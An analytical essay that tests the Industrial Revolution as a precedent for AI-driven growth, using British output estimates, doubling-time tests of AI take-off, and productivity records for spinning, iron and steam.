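# The Industrial Revolution as a Precedent for Future Leaps in Technology and Growth

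## The argument from the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was the shift in British production from hand tools, muscle and wood to machines, factories and coal between about 1760 and 1850. Most historians consider it the start of the sustained economic growth that continues today. When writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want a precedent for a technology that changes the growth of a whole economy, they usually cite the Industrial Revolution. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, has spoken of a coming change ten times as large.

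People who use the precedent seldom write the argument out. In full it has five steps:

1. The means of production (the tools, machines, energy sources, land and materials with which people make goods) changed their basis once, in Britain between about 1760 and 1850.
2. Output afterwards grew about ten times faster than before, and the faster growth lasted.
3. Well-informed people of the time, economists among them, did not expect this.
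4. Another change of the same kind is therefore credible, even if most experts today do not expect one.
5. AI is the technology most likely to bring it about.

The claims about Britain, growth and what contemporaries expected are historical, so records can support or weaken them. The claim that a second change is credible is an inference from very few cases. The observation that contemporaries missed the first change is meant to answer the obvious objection that economists would surely see a second one coming. A reader may accept the history, and even accept that such a change could happen again, and still doubt that AI resembles coal and steam in the ways that mattered.

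### What changed in Britain

In 1750 most British yarn came from spinning wheels in cottages, and most British iron came from furnaces that burned charcoal. People, animals, wind and falling water supplied nearly all the power. A century later steam engines powered machines in cotton mills, ironmasters smelted iron with coke (coal baked to remove impurities), and railways carried the goods.

Arnold Toynbee, who lectured on the Industrial Revolution at Oxford in 1881, did much to establish its name and dates. His *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England*, published in 1884, dated its start to 1760. He held that before then the old industrial system prevailed and none of the great mechanical inventions had been introduced. By his figures, the population of England and Wales grew by less than 18% in the first half of the eighteenth century and by more than 52% in the second. He put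 enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, at about 11,000 acres a year between 1710 and 1760 and about 80,000 a year between 1760 and 1845.

Toynbee's figures for towns, however, show rapid growth before 1760. Between 1685 and about 1760, Liverpool grew roughly tenfold, and Birmingham and Sheffield roughly sevenfold. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had been pumping water out of mines since 1712. Toynbee also had no census earlier than 1801 to work from, and he acknowledged that the older counts were unreliable. The year 1760 is better read as the approximate start of a faster phase than as the moment when one system replaced another.

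"Means of production" is one of Karl Marx's terms. In *Capital Volume One*, he divided any piece of work into the work itself, the material worked on, and the instruments used to work on it. The material and instruments together are the means of production. For a spinner, they include the cotton and the spindle and, in a wider sense, the workshop and the canal that serves it. Marx thought that economic epochs differ less in what people make than in how they make it and with what instruments. In these terms, the first step of the argument means, for example, that people still made cloth in 1850 but the things they used to make it had changed.

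In his chapter on machinery, Marx wrote that the revolution in production began with labour in the older workshops, but with the instruments of labour in modern industry. He described a developed machine as having a motor, a transmission and a working tool. A steam engine generates its own motion instead of relying on a stream, as a water-wheel does, so a mill-owner could build away from the river.

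Twenty years earlier, in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx had tied forms of society to such instruments, matching the hand-mill with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist. He reasoned that when people acquire new productive forces, they change the way they earn their living, and with it all their social relations. In the same book he also described changes that came before the machines. He dated machinery proper to the end of the eighteenth century and traced the older workshop to accumulated capital, American gold and silver, the sea route to the East Indies and the peasants whom landowners had pushed off the land, so the machines arrived in a society that was already changing. Read without this history, the steam-mill line wrongly suggests that a new machine is enough to remake an economy.

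### Growth and discontinuity

The doubling time is the number of years that output takes to double at a given annual growth rate. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate when that rate is small. An economy that grows by 0.2% a year doubles in about 350 years, and one that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35. A tenfold rise in the growth rate therefore cuts the doubling time to about a tenth. Another tenfold rise, from today's 3% or so, would bring world growth to about 30% a year, and output would then double in less than three years.

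Output can grow simply because there are more workers, more fields or more machines. Total factor productivity, or productivity for short, is the part of output that the amounts of land, labour and capital do not explain. Economists estimate its growth as a remainder:

growth of productivity = growth of output − (*a* × growth of capital + *b* × growth of labour + *c* × growth of land)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of income that go to each input, and they add up to one. If output grows by 2% while every input grows by 1.5%, productivity has grown by 0.5%. The distinction between growth in inputs and growth in productivity matters for Britain because, on Toynbee's figures, the population rose by half in fifty years, so some of the extra output came from having more workers.

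"Discontinuity" has at least three senses, and much of the dispute over the precedent comes from mixing them.

| Sense | What changes | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | A level: one measure rises at once by many years' worth of earlier progress | Yarn spun per worker per hour, after the spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s |
| Acceleration | A rate: output goes on growing, but lastingly faster | British output, which grew faster in the nineteenth century than in the early eighteenth |
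| Regime change | A structure: something different comes to limit output | Coal in place of wood and fodder, so that the area of land no longer capped the supply of energy |

A technological jump, an acceleration in growth and a regime change can each happen without the others. A jump in a small trade hardly affects national output. Growth can accelerate through thousands of modest improvements, none of them a jump, and a regime change may take a century and barely show in the statistics at first. The argument from the Industrial Revolution starts with a regime change in the means of production and goes on to an acceleration in growth. The evidence people offer for AI is often a jump, such as a program that finishes in minutes a task that used to take days. Inferring faster growth from such a jump requires further premises about how much of the economy the task makes up and what else limits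 output.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, adopt the economic historian Joel Mokyr's description of the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition after which "the old parameters no longer hold". Such a regime change implies that growth rates from before the transition are a poor guide to growth after it, though it does not by itself determine how fast the transition happens. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses the same term to reassure. He describes phase transitions as rapid but governable, and says the Industrial Revolution unfolded in waves, within limits set by politics and resources.

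### How the comparison reached AI

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the Industrial Revolution with the arrival of machines that make decisions. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no wage that a labourer with pick and shovel could live on was low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He thought the modern revolution would devalue the brain in the same way, at least for simpler and more routine decisions, though skilled scientists might survive it as skilled carpenters had survived the first.

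Wiener kept the comparison in a later book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which has a chapter titled "The First and the Second Industrial Revolution". He wrote that the new machines would affect manual and white-collar work alike. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported his warning that automatic factories might arrive faster than society could provide for the people they replaced. It added that many businessmen believed the change was already under way, though they were early by at least decades.

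Wiener's comparison concerns what machines replace and what happens to wages, and does not depend on how fast output grows. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) accept the contrast between muscle and mind but conclude that written language is a closer precedent than the Industrial Revolution.

The size of the Industrial Revolution entered the discussion as a yardstick with Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that a system can meet in any of three ways:

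- It can do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology of surveillance or war.

Karnofsky concluded from history only that it was a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented or impossible, since two had occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but the Industrial Revolution hardly figured in that estimate. He looked at surveys of AI researchers, which he distrusted, and relied mainly on long conversations with a few technical advisers. He acknowledged that he could not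 hope to be highly convincing about the estimate.

The definition therefore uses the Industrial Revolution as a scale for how large an AI system's effects would have to be for the system to count as transformative. It gives no reason to think that any system will have effects that large. In a later note, Open Philanthropy explains that it wants to make clear how extreme a change the term refers to. It calls the forecast itself very contentious and does not try to justify it. The glossary entry *Transformative AI* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, adds that the term refers to effects on the world, unlike terms such as "superintelligence" that refer to abilities.

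A test of a system's abilities therefore cannot show that it is transformative in the first, rougher sense. Karnofsky's item about jobs and wages does describe an ability, and he thought a system with that ability would quite likely bring about the transition, but he noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. A machine might be able to do half the world's paid work while law, habit or a shortage of something else kept output from growing much faster. The definitions cannot settle how wide this gap between ability and growth is, but the industrial precedent ought to help.

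Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that nobody had said what "comparable to" the Industrial Revolution would mean. They start with practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo, and grade it by how broad and how extreme it is. "Narrowly transformative AI" would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative AI" would change most of the important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. "Radically transformative AI" would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The labels are easy to confuse because Karnofsky's "transformative" matches their "radically transformative", while their plain "transformative" means something smaller.

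Steam and electricity are both general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries use them and that they keep improving and prompting further inventions. But under this grading, only steam belongs to a transition of the highest grade, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open why it led to so much more than electricity did. Evidence that AI is spreading through every industry therefore supports predicting a change the size of electrification. It is not enough to predict a second Industrial Revolution, though people often use it that way.

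They also found no agreement that any single technology had ever produced a change of that level on its own. Steam may have driven the early stages of the Industrial Revolution, but the whole of it seems to have needed a cluster of technologies and perhaps favourable social conditions. They suggest that AI might supply its own cluster, because one underlying method yields language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. This is reasonable, but the British cluster included cotton machinery, iron, coal mining and railways, which had separate origins and relieved different shortages. Several uses of one method may not relieve such different shortages.

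It is not settled whether the Industrial Revolution broke with earlier trends. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies precedents for AI, opens with "We do not have a considered view on this topic", a sentence that was still there in August 2026. In what it calls a "very crude analysis", the group plotted world output against its doubling time and found the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the earlier trend. AI Impacts reasons that if the speed-up was a very improbable departure, then new technologies can sometimes change the growth of the world economy by themselves. But the machines of 1760 to 1850 explain less of the speed-up if growth had been heading that way for centuries, and a new machine is then weaker evidence that another leap in growth is near.

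## How much growth rose, and how quickly

Nobody measured Britain's national output in the eighteenth century, so economists must estimate it from other records to tell how far growth rose after 1760. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011) did this year by year in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*. For farming, they multiplied the acres under each crop by yields from surviving farm accounts and inventories, then subtracted the grain used for seed or fed to working animals. For industry, they used production series for goods such as coal, iron and cloth, and the number of new book titles as a proxy for printing. For services, they tracked trade, transport, finance, housing and government spending, and assumed that domestic service grew in step with the population. They then weighted each sector by its share in the value of national output, working back from a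 detailed table of the economy for 1841.

Each of these steps is open to dispute, and the estimates have changed considerably. *British Economic Growth 1688–1959* (1962), by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, was a pioneering attempt to measure growth across the whole economy. It found a marked acceleration after 1785, with output per head rising more than three times as fast as in the rest of the eighteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these figures downwards in a series of works between 1982 and 1992. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, compared the two sets of figures. Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors extended the annual estimates back to 1270 in a 2015 book, and Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, reprints its growth rates.

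| Estimate | Period | Total output (% a year) | Output per head (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole (1962) | 1760–1831 | about 2 | about 0.9 |
| Crafts and Harley (1985–1992) | 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| | 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| | 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| | 1801–1831 | 1.90 | 0.52 |
| Broadberry and co-authors (2015) | 1700–1750s | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| | 1750s–1800s | 1.21 | 0.44 |
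| | 1800s–1850s | 2.08 | 0.74 |
| | 1850s–1870 | 2.12 | 0.58 |

The rates for Deane and Cole are rough averages derived from Wrigley's comparison. In the middle group, the totals come from Crafts and Harley's 1992 article and the rates per head from Crafts's 1985 book. For total output after the 1850s, Broadberry's table has 0.12%, which must be a misprint for 2.12%, since population grew by 1.54% and output per head by 0.58%. Even with this correction, the last row is doubtful, because the 2011 paper has output per head growing by 1.21% a year between the 1830s and the 1860s.

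The first revision was the largest. Output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 on Deane and Cole's figures, but by only 29% on Crafts's. Estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century hardly changed, so slower growth before then means that the economy was larger to begin with. Wrigley calculated that output in 1760 must have been about 60% larger than Deane and Cole supposed.

Much of Britain's lead over its neighbours must then predate the factories. In 1800 about 40% of working Englishmen were in agriculture, against 65 to 80% in most of continental Europe. In the second half of the eighteenth century England had about 8% of Europe's people but about 70% of its urban growth. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) likewise dates the start of English productivity growth to about 1600. However, Wrigley also points out that the Netherlands had reached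 similar shares of people in farming and in towns a century before England, but its economy then stagnated for most of the eighteenth century. A long build-up like the one that preceded England's Industrial Revolution therefore did not lead to one in the Netherlands.

### Why the weights decide the total

Part of the revision concerned the weight given to cotton and iron. Walther Hoffmann's index of British industry, published in 1955, drew on production series that covered only 56% of industrial output. To fill the gap, he scaled up the weight of every industry he had data for, including cotton and iron. By Harley's figures, cotton output grew by about 2,200% between 1770 and 1815 and iron by about 350%, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200%. Broadberry and colleagues explain that Hoffmann's method in effect doubled the weight of two unrepresentative industries. Harley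 and Crafts instead scaled up only the weights of the other industries.

A simple example, with invented growth rates, shows how much this matters. Suppose cotton and iron make up 12% of industrial output and grow by 6% a year. Other industries with records make up 44%, industries without records make up another 44%, and both grow by 1%. True industrial growth is then

0.12 × 6% + 0.88 × 1% = 1.6%.

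Someone who has only the recorded industries and scales them up to fill the whole will give cotton and iron a weight of 12/56, or about 21%. The estimate becomes

0.21 × 6% + 0.79 × 1% ≈ 2.1%.

In this example, estimated industrial growth is about 30% too high, even though every figure for cotton and iron is correct. Industry was about a third of the British economy, so the mistake would add less than 0.2 percentage points to national growth. Deane and Cole's total was also too high for other reasons. They divided nineteenth-century incomes from trade and transport by a price index that made commerce grow implausibly fast, and Harley thought they had given overseas trade too much weight.

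The same example shows how a sudden change in a few industries can produce a smooth, gradual change in national output. If both groups keep growing at their original rates, cotton and iron make up 37% of industrial output after 30 years and 60% after 50. Industrial growth therefore rises from 1.6% at the start to 2.8% and then 4.0%, although neither group is growing faster than before.

Falling prices slow this process. When a product becomes cheaper, its share of the value of output grows less than its quantity does, and may even shrink. Between 1759 and 1801 British industry grew by 1.54% a year and farming by 0.85%, yet industry's share of national output fell from about 35% to between 31% and 33%, because food prices rose much more than the prices of manufactured goods. The estimates value cloth at roughly what people paid for it at the time, so the sectors whose techniques improved most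 can lose weight in the total because those improvements lowered their prices.

### The case against national totals

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied to the gradualists in "Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution" (1992), partly by criticizing their measurements. Glass, pottery, chemicals and distilling had changed greatly in these years but were missing from the output series. Crafts had assumed that services grew only modestly, although transport, finance and the law were visibly changing. New firms were often small and left few records, and counts of goods don't capture improvements in quality. Berg and Hudson thought that these gaps all made growth look slower than it was, so the errors would not cancel out.

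They also thought national growth was the wrong thing to look at. In their account, the revolution was a change in how and where people worked: employers took on more women and children, regions specialised, and labour moved between occupations. They rejected the division of the economy into a few modern industries and a stagnant remainder. The paper and wool industries adopted new techniques but grew slowly, while coal mining and building grew fast with old ones. They also used Crafts's own international comparison to argue against him. Of the seven countries he had studied, only Britain and Hungary had a prolonged rise in industry's trend growth rate. Germany and Russia plainly industrialised too, so either the national figures are poor or a rising trend is a poor sign of industrialisation.

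Peter Temin added an argument based on trade a few years later. Britain exported pottery, silverware, soap and stationery as well as cotton and iron. He reasoned that if technique had advanced only in cotton and iron, Britain would have specialised in those and imported the other goods.

Crafts and Harley stood by their figures. They built a model of British trade in which population grows fast and each extra farm worker adds less output than the last. They found that such a country would export many kinds of manufactured goods even if technology improved in only a few industries. They agreed that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was unprecedented and that industry had changed society. But they did not accept that inventions in manufacturing had caused growth to rise sharply within a single generation.

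Later research has mostly supported Crafts and Harley on total growth. Broadberry and colleagues replaced the assumption about commerce with measured volumes of trade, transport and finance, and still found that services grew by only 1.08% a year between 1700 and 1830, against 1.05% in the Crafts–Harley estimates. The objection about quality is harder to test because few records describe quality. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts partly revised his view, concluding that output per industrial worker grew faster than the revisions of the 1980s had allowed, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. More people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed, so the later growth of output owed less to extra workers. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, still concluded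 that growth accelerated gradually, without a take-off.

Berg and Hudson's evidence about technique, regions and work is relevant to whether there was a regime change, and slow national growth does not refute that evidence. But it cannot support a claim that output began to grow ten times faster. Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for much faster growth has to rely on the national totals, despite their faults.

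### Doubling times

The table below gives growth rates and their doubling times. The first row covers England and comes from Broadberry's 2015 book. The other rows cover Great Britain and come from the 2011 paper, which compares ten-year averages so that wars and bad harvests do not distort the result.

| Period | Total output: growth (% a year) | Years to double | Output per head: growth (% a year) | Years to double |
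|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1700 | 0.22 | 315 | 0.18 | 385 |
| 1700s–1760s | 0.55 | 126 | 0.22 | 315 |
| 1760s–1780s | 0.93 | 75 | 0.19 | 365 |
| 1780s–1800s | 1.65 | 42 | 0.57 | 122 |
| 1800s–1830s | 1.85 | 38 | 0.41 | 169 |
| 1830s–1860s | 2.38 | 29 | 1.21 | 58 |

Growth in total output rose from each period to the next and roughly quadrupled in about a century. Growth in output per head rose less regularly. It was about 0.2% a year until the 1780s, then increased, fell after 1800 and passed 1% only after 1830, so most of the rise took about five decades. These figures depend on the years chosen. For 1801 to 1830, the paper's single-year data give growth per head of 0.16% a year, less than half the rate from ten-year averages.

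The claim that growth rose tenfold is nearly right for total output, which grew by an average of 0.22% a year in 1270–1700 and 2.08% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century. But the earlier average includes the Black Death, which reduced both population and output. English output was already growing by 0.78% a year between the 1650s and 1700, and growth rose less than threefold from that rate. Measured against the full 1270–1700 average, growth in output per head rose only about fourfold, from 0.18% to 0.74% a year, so much of the tenfold rise came from faster population growth.

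Output per head had grown this fast before. It rose by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.82% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century, both slightly above the rate for 1800 to 1850. In those earlier periods the population was falling, so each person had more land and equipment, and such growth could not go on for long. After 1800 output per head grew while the population rose by 1.34% a year. Broadberry concludes that the Industrial Revolution was less a matter of faster growth than of fewer and milder years of decline. Growth continued, but the rate did not keep rising. British output per head grew by 0.8% a year between 1870 and 1913, and its growth did not reach 2.4% a year until after the Second World War.

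### The doubling test

People who debate how quickly advanced AI might transform the world, a process they call take-off, use doubling times to distinguish a slow take-off from a fast one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed in 2018 that a take-off counts as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one, and as fast otherwise. The same four-to-one ratio applies at other speeds, so in a slow take-off an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. The distinction matters because a slow take-off would give people warning, in the form of several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme phase.

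AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the rule to the past. The group used estimates of world output, most of them by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, to calculate how long output took to double at each date. It then checked whether output had already doubled over a period four times as long before that doubling began. The Industrial Revolution passed this test, so it counts as slow by this standard. Only two doublings failed, both in prehistory: the one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, less certainly, the one between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

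The blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which also uses DeLong's estimates, gives a simpler list of doublings that supports the same conclusion. Starting from the year 0, world output took about 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100 and 40. Each doubling took more than a quarter as long as the one before. The sharpest drop, from 600 years to 200, came with the doubling that ended in 1765, when the factory age had barely begun.

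The two results are not independent, because they share most of their data, and those data are thin. One medieval case shows how easily the conclusion can change. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. AI Impacts leaves this case off its list only because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before a decline. In May 2020, AI Impacts also added a note that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong", without saying what the error was.

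British data are better and allow a separate check. Chaining together the growth rates in Broadberry shows that output doubled between about 1505 and 1615, and again by about 1735, 1805 and 1840. These doublings took roughly 110, 120, 70 and 35 years, so Britain passes comfortably from the second doubling on. The first doubling also passes, because output had risen about 2.8-fold between the Domesday survey of 1086 and 1270, doubling roughly every 125 years. Almost all of that earlier rise came from population growth.

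Output per head gives a different answer, because Britain fails the test on this measure. It doubled in about 150 years, between the 1650s and the 1800s, so the rule requires an earlier doubling within 600 years. The record contains no such doubling, though it goes back only some 570 years from the 1650s. The largest earlier rise was about 74%, from the 1350s to the 1600s. If the count starts in 1700 instead, Britain passes, because by then output per head had more than doubled from its low point after the Black Death. The result is too fragile to rely on, since moving the start by about 45 years reverses it.

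Growth can also accelerate a great deal and still pass the test. Britain passed even though its doubling time fell from about 120 years to 35, because each doubling took roughly half as long as the one before. World output now takes more than 20 years to double. If that time halved repeatedly in the same way, the world would go through a decade of growth at about 7% a year and then five years at about 15%, which most people would notice, before anything close to a one-year doubling.

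A new technology can change more than output, including the balance of power between continents. European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before the growth of world output had clearly picked up.

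## Abrupt change in spinning, iron and steam

National totals smooth out sudden changes in a few trades, so jumps are easier to find in the output of one machine or the price of one good. Spinning, iron and steam are the usual examples from the Industrial Revolution, though they did not all change in the same way.

### How the spinning machines worked

Spinning has three steps: drawing out loose fibres, twisting them together, and winding the yarn onto a spindle. On the hand wheel, one woman did all three, one thread at a time. *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning 1835*, an extract from an early history of the cotton trade, describes how she turned the wheel with one hand and drew out the cotton with the other, first to make a thick, lightly twisted roving and then to turn the roving into yarn. She had to stop to wind on each length. Baines wrote that thousands of these wheels,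 turning all day, could not keep up with the weavers.

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, kept the stop-start motion of the spinning wheel but worked a whole row of spindles. The spinner clamped the rovings in a sliding bar and pulled it back to draw out all the threads at once, while a single wheel turned the spindles to add twist. Pushing the bar in again wound the yarn onto the spindles. The jenny was hand-powered and small enough for a cottage. Its soft yarn suited the weft, which a weaver passes from side to side, but was too weak for the warp, the threads held taut on the loom, so British weavers kept using linen for the warp.

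Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, spun yarn continuously. Pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before, stretched the roving, and a spindle twisted it and wound it on at the same time. This yarn was strong enough for warps. Samuel Crompton's mule, of about 1779, combined the water frame with the spinning jenny. Rollers let out the roving while a carriage of spindles moved away from them to stretch and twist it, then the yarn wound on as the carriage returned.

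The mule spun yarn that was both fine and strong, which let British manufacturers match Indian muslin. In *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods*, Munro (2012) argues that inventors sought this quality more than cheaper yarn because they wanted to win foreign markets. He warns that other economic historians give a different account.

### How much faster spinning became

Spinners grade yarn by its count, the number of 840-yard hanks that weigh one pound. A pound of yarn is about 7.6 miles long at a coarse 16 count and about 38 miles long at a fine 80 count. The best-known estimates of the gain from machinery are for 80-count yarn and come from Harold Catling, a historian of the spinning mule. Munro's list of hours agrees with Catling's estimates and extends to 1972. The gains and yearly rates below follow from Munro's hours and dates.

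| Technique | Date | Hours to spin 100 lb | Gain over the row above | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian hand spinning | 18th century | over 50,000 | | |
| Crompton's mule | 1779 | 2,000 | 25-fold | no meaningful rate |
| Water-powered mule | 1800 | 300 | 6.7-fold | 9.5% |
| Roberts's automatic mule | 1825 | 135 | 2.2-fold | 3.2% |
| Modern machines | 1972 | 40 | 3.4-fold | 0.8% |

Some of the dates are approximate. Larger mills were already using power-assisted mules by the mid-1790s, and dating the 300-hour figure to 1795 would raise that rate to nearly 13% a year. Catling's estimate for 1825 is also for power-assisted mules, which still needed a skilled spinner, but Munro attributes it to the automatic mule that Richard Roberts introduced that year.

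The 25-fold gain is the most doubtful figure in the table. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, point out that nobody in Britain spun 80-count yarn before the mule, so Catling had to take his starting figure from Indian spinners. The mule created a new product in Britain, so there was no earlier trend for it to break. Maw and colleagues instead estimated how many hanks one worker spun in a day, at the counts each technique usually produced.

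| Technique | Date | Hanks per worker per day | Multiple of the hand wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel | 1760s | 8 | 1 |
| Jenny, 16 spindles | 1770s | 26 | 3.2 |
| Hand mule, 48 spindles | 1770s | 40 | 5 |
| Water frame, 48 spindles | 1770s | 51 | 6.4 |
| Hand mule, 169 spindles | 1790s | 141 | 18 |
| Throstle (a lighter water frame) | early 1830s | 761 | 95 |
| Power-assisted mule | early 1830s | 828 | 104 |

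The early jenny had 16 spindles but spun only 3.2 times as much yarn as a hand wheel. Each spindle produced 1.6 hanks a day, compared with eight on the wheel, because the machine could not match the touch of human fingers and the spinner kept stopping to mend broken threads. The eight-hank figure is a compromise. The economic historian Robert Allen puts hand spinning at a pound a day, or 16 hanks of 16-count yarn, which would reduce the jenny's gain to 1.6-fold. Counting the people who prepared the cotton also lowers the 3.2-fold gain, to about twofold.

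Catling's figures and those of Maw and colleagues differ by a factor of five on the mule's first effect, but they show similar growth afterward. On Catling's figures, the fine yarn spun per hour of work rose by 6.0% a year between 1779 and 1825. Maw and colleagues estimate that output per worker on the mule rose by about 5.9% a year between 1779 and the early 1830s. At that rate, productivity doubled every twelve years for half a century.

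Most of the hundredfold gain therefore came after the famous inventions. From the 1790s to the early 1830s, output per mule worker rose almost sixfold: the average mule had 76% more spindles, each worker looked after 39% more mules, and each spindle produced 140% more yarn, mainly because it ran faster. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, a study of fourteen firms' records, also finds that output per worker in mule spinning grew fastest between 1790 and 1815, well after Crompton's invention.

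Mules also replaced older machines quickly. In the 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery that Maw and colleagues collected, mules first appeared in 1788 and outnumbered jennies by about 1795. In 1811, Samuel Crompton counted 90% of all spindles on mules, though he made the count to support a claim for compensation and may have tilted it in his favour.

Yarn prices show how uneven the change was. In the ten years from the late 1780s, the inflation-adjusted price of very fine 100-count yarn fell by 85%, while that of coarse 18-count yarn fell by only 23%. The fine yarn gives stronger evidence of a sudden break, but most of the trade was in coarser grades.

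### Iron and steel

An ironmaster who smelted ore with coke instead of charcoal no longer needed a forest near the furnace. The furnace produced pig iron, which is brittle because it contains so much carbon. Burning out the carbon turned it into wrought iron, which a smith can bend and hammer. In Henry Cort's puddling process of the 1780s, coal burned in a separate chamber so that its sulphur did not spoil the metal. The puddler stirred the molten iron while the carbon burned off, gathered the iron into a pasty lump, and passed it to grooved rollers that squeezed out the waste and shaped the bar.

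Coke, puddling and steam power together allowed much larger ironworks. According to Munro, they grew from 350 tons a year to more than 10,000 as firms brought mines, furnaces and rolling mills under one owner. Britain went from importing iron to exporting it. Iron output rose 350% between 1770 and 1815, an average of 3.4% a year, but this fast and sustained growth included no obvious single leap.

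Steel, which has more carbon than wrought iron and less than pig iron, is a better candidate for an abrupt change. Before the 1850s, steelmakers packed wrought iron bars in charcoal and heated them for up to a week. According to Grace's Guide, each ton of steel took up to three tons of coke to make and sold for £50 to £60. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto describe one important improvement, Benjamin Huntsman's crucible process of 1742, and no further advance for over a century. Steelmaking techniques therefore hardly changed during the Industrial Revolution.

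Henry Bessemer's process, patented in 1855, made steel by blowing air through molten pig iron. The oxygen burned out the carbon, which released enough heat to keep the metal liquid. Workers then added back as much carbon as they wanted. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Steel Industry in the British Industrial Revolution*, the larger converters made up to 30 tons in 20 to 30 minutes, while a working day had once yielded about 5 tons. That is more than a hundred times the old hourly rate.

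How far the price of steel fell is less clear. Flavell-While's *Henry Bessemer* reports a fall from £50–60 a ton to £6–7, while World History Encyclopedia gives a price of £4 by 1875. *Progress Of Bessemer Steel*, an account from the period, puts Bessemer steel rails at £10 to £18 a ton in the years before 1875. The old price of £50 or more was also for steel used in razors, files and cutting tools. Railways had used wrought iron, which cost £10 to £15 a ton around 1850, so they saw no abrupt fall in the price of rails. Bessemer rails were at first no cheaper than iron ones, but they lasted longer.

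Steel output took longer still to grow. Bishop's *The Beginnings of Cheap Steel* describes steel as a bottleneck that held back machine tools and transport until the situation changed completely between 1855 and 1865. Those dates fit the change in technique better than the growth in output. World production of Bessemer steel was only 400,000 tons in 1869, while Britain alone made two million tons of wrought iron a year around 1850. But British steel output grew from perhaps 50,000 tons in 1850 to 1.3 million in 1880, or about 11.5% a year.

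Much of the growth in steel replaced iron. King (2018), in *The zenith of iron and the transition to mild steel*, estimates that British puddled iron peaked in the 1870s, about twenty years after Bessemer's patent, and then declined rapidly. Britain's combined output of iron and steel rose from 5.44 million tons in 1875 to 6.0 million in 1899, or 0.4% a year. Tonnage understates the benefit, since a ton of steel is more useful than a ton of iron. Even so, the industry's most dramatic change of technique did not make its total output grow faster in those years.

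### Steam

Engineers measured the efficiency of pumping engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could lift one foot on one bushel of coal. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, by William Pole, reports that John Smeaton tested fifteen Newcomen engines at Newcastle in 1769 and found an average duty of 5.59 million. James Watt's engines condensed their steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot. Pole gives an average duty of 19.57 million for seventeen of them in Cornwall in 1793.

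One horsepower, kept up for an hour, lifts 1.98 million pounds by one foot. The coal an engine burned per horsepower-hour was therefore

1.98 million × weight of a bushel ÷ duty.

With the Cornish bushel of 94 lb, this comes to about 33 lb of coal for the Newcomen engines and 9.5 lb for Watt's. The bushel varied by district, and one of 84 lb would lower both figures by about a tenth. Pole explains the term using the example of a duty of forty million, and an engine that reached it would burn about 4.7 lb.

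Watt's gain over the older engines was 3.5-fold, slightly more than the jenny's over the hand wheel. Spread over the 24 years between the two tests, this is 5.4% a year, close to the long-run rate for the mule. Steam therefore improved abruptly with Watt and gradually after him.

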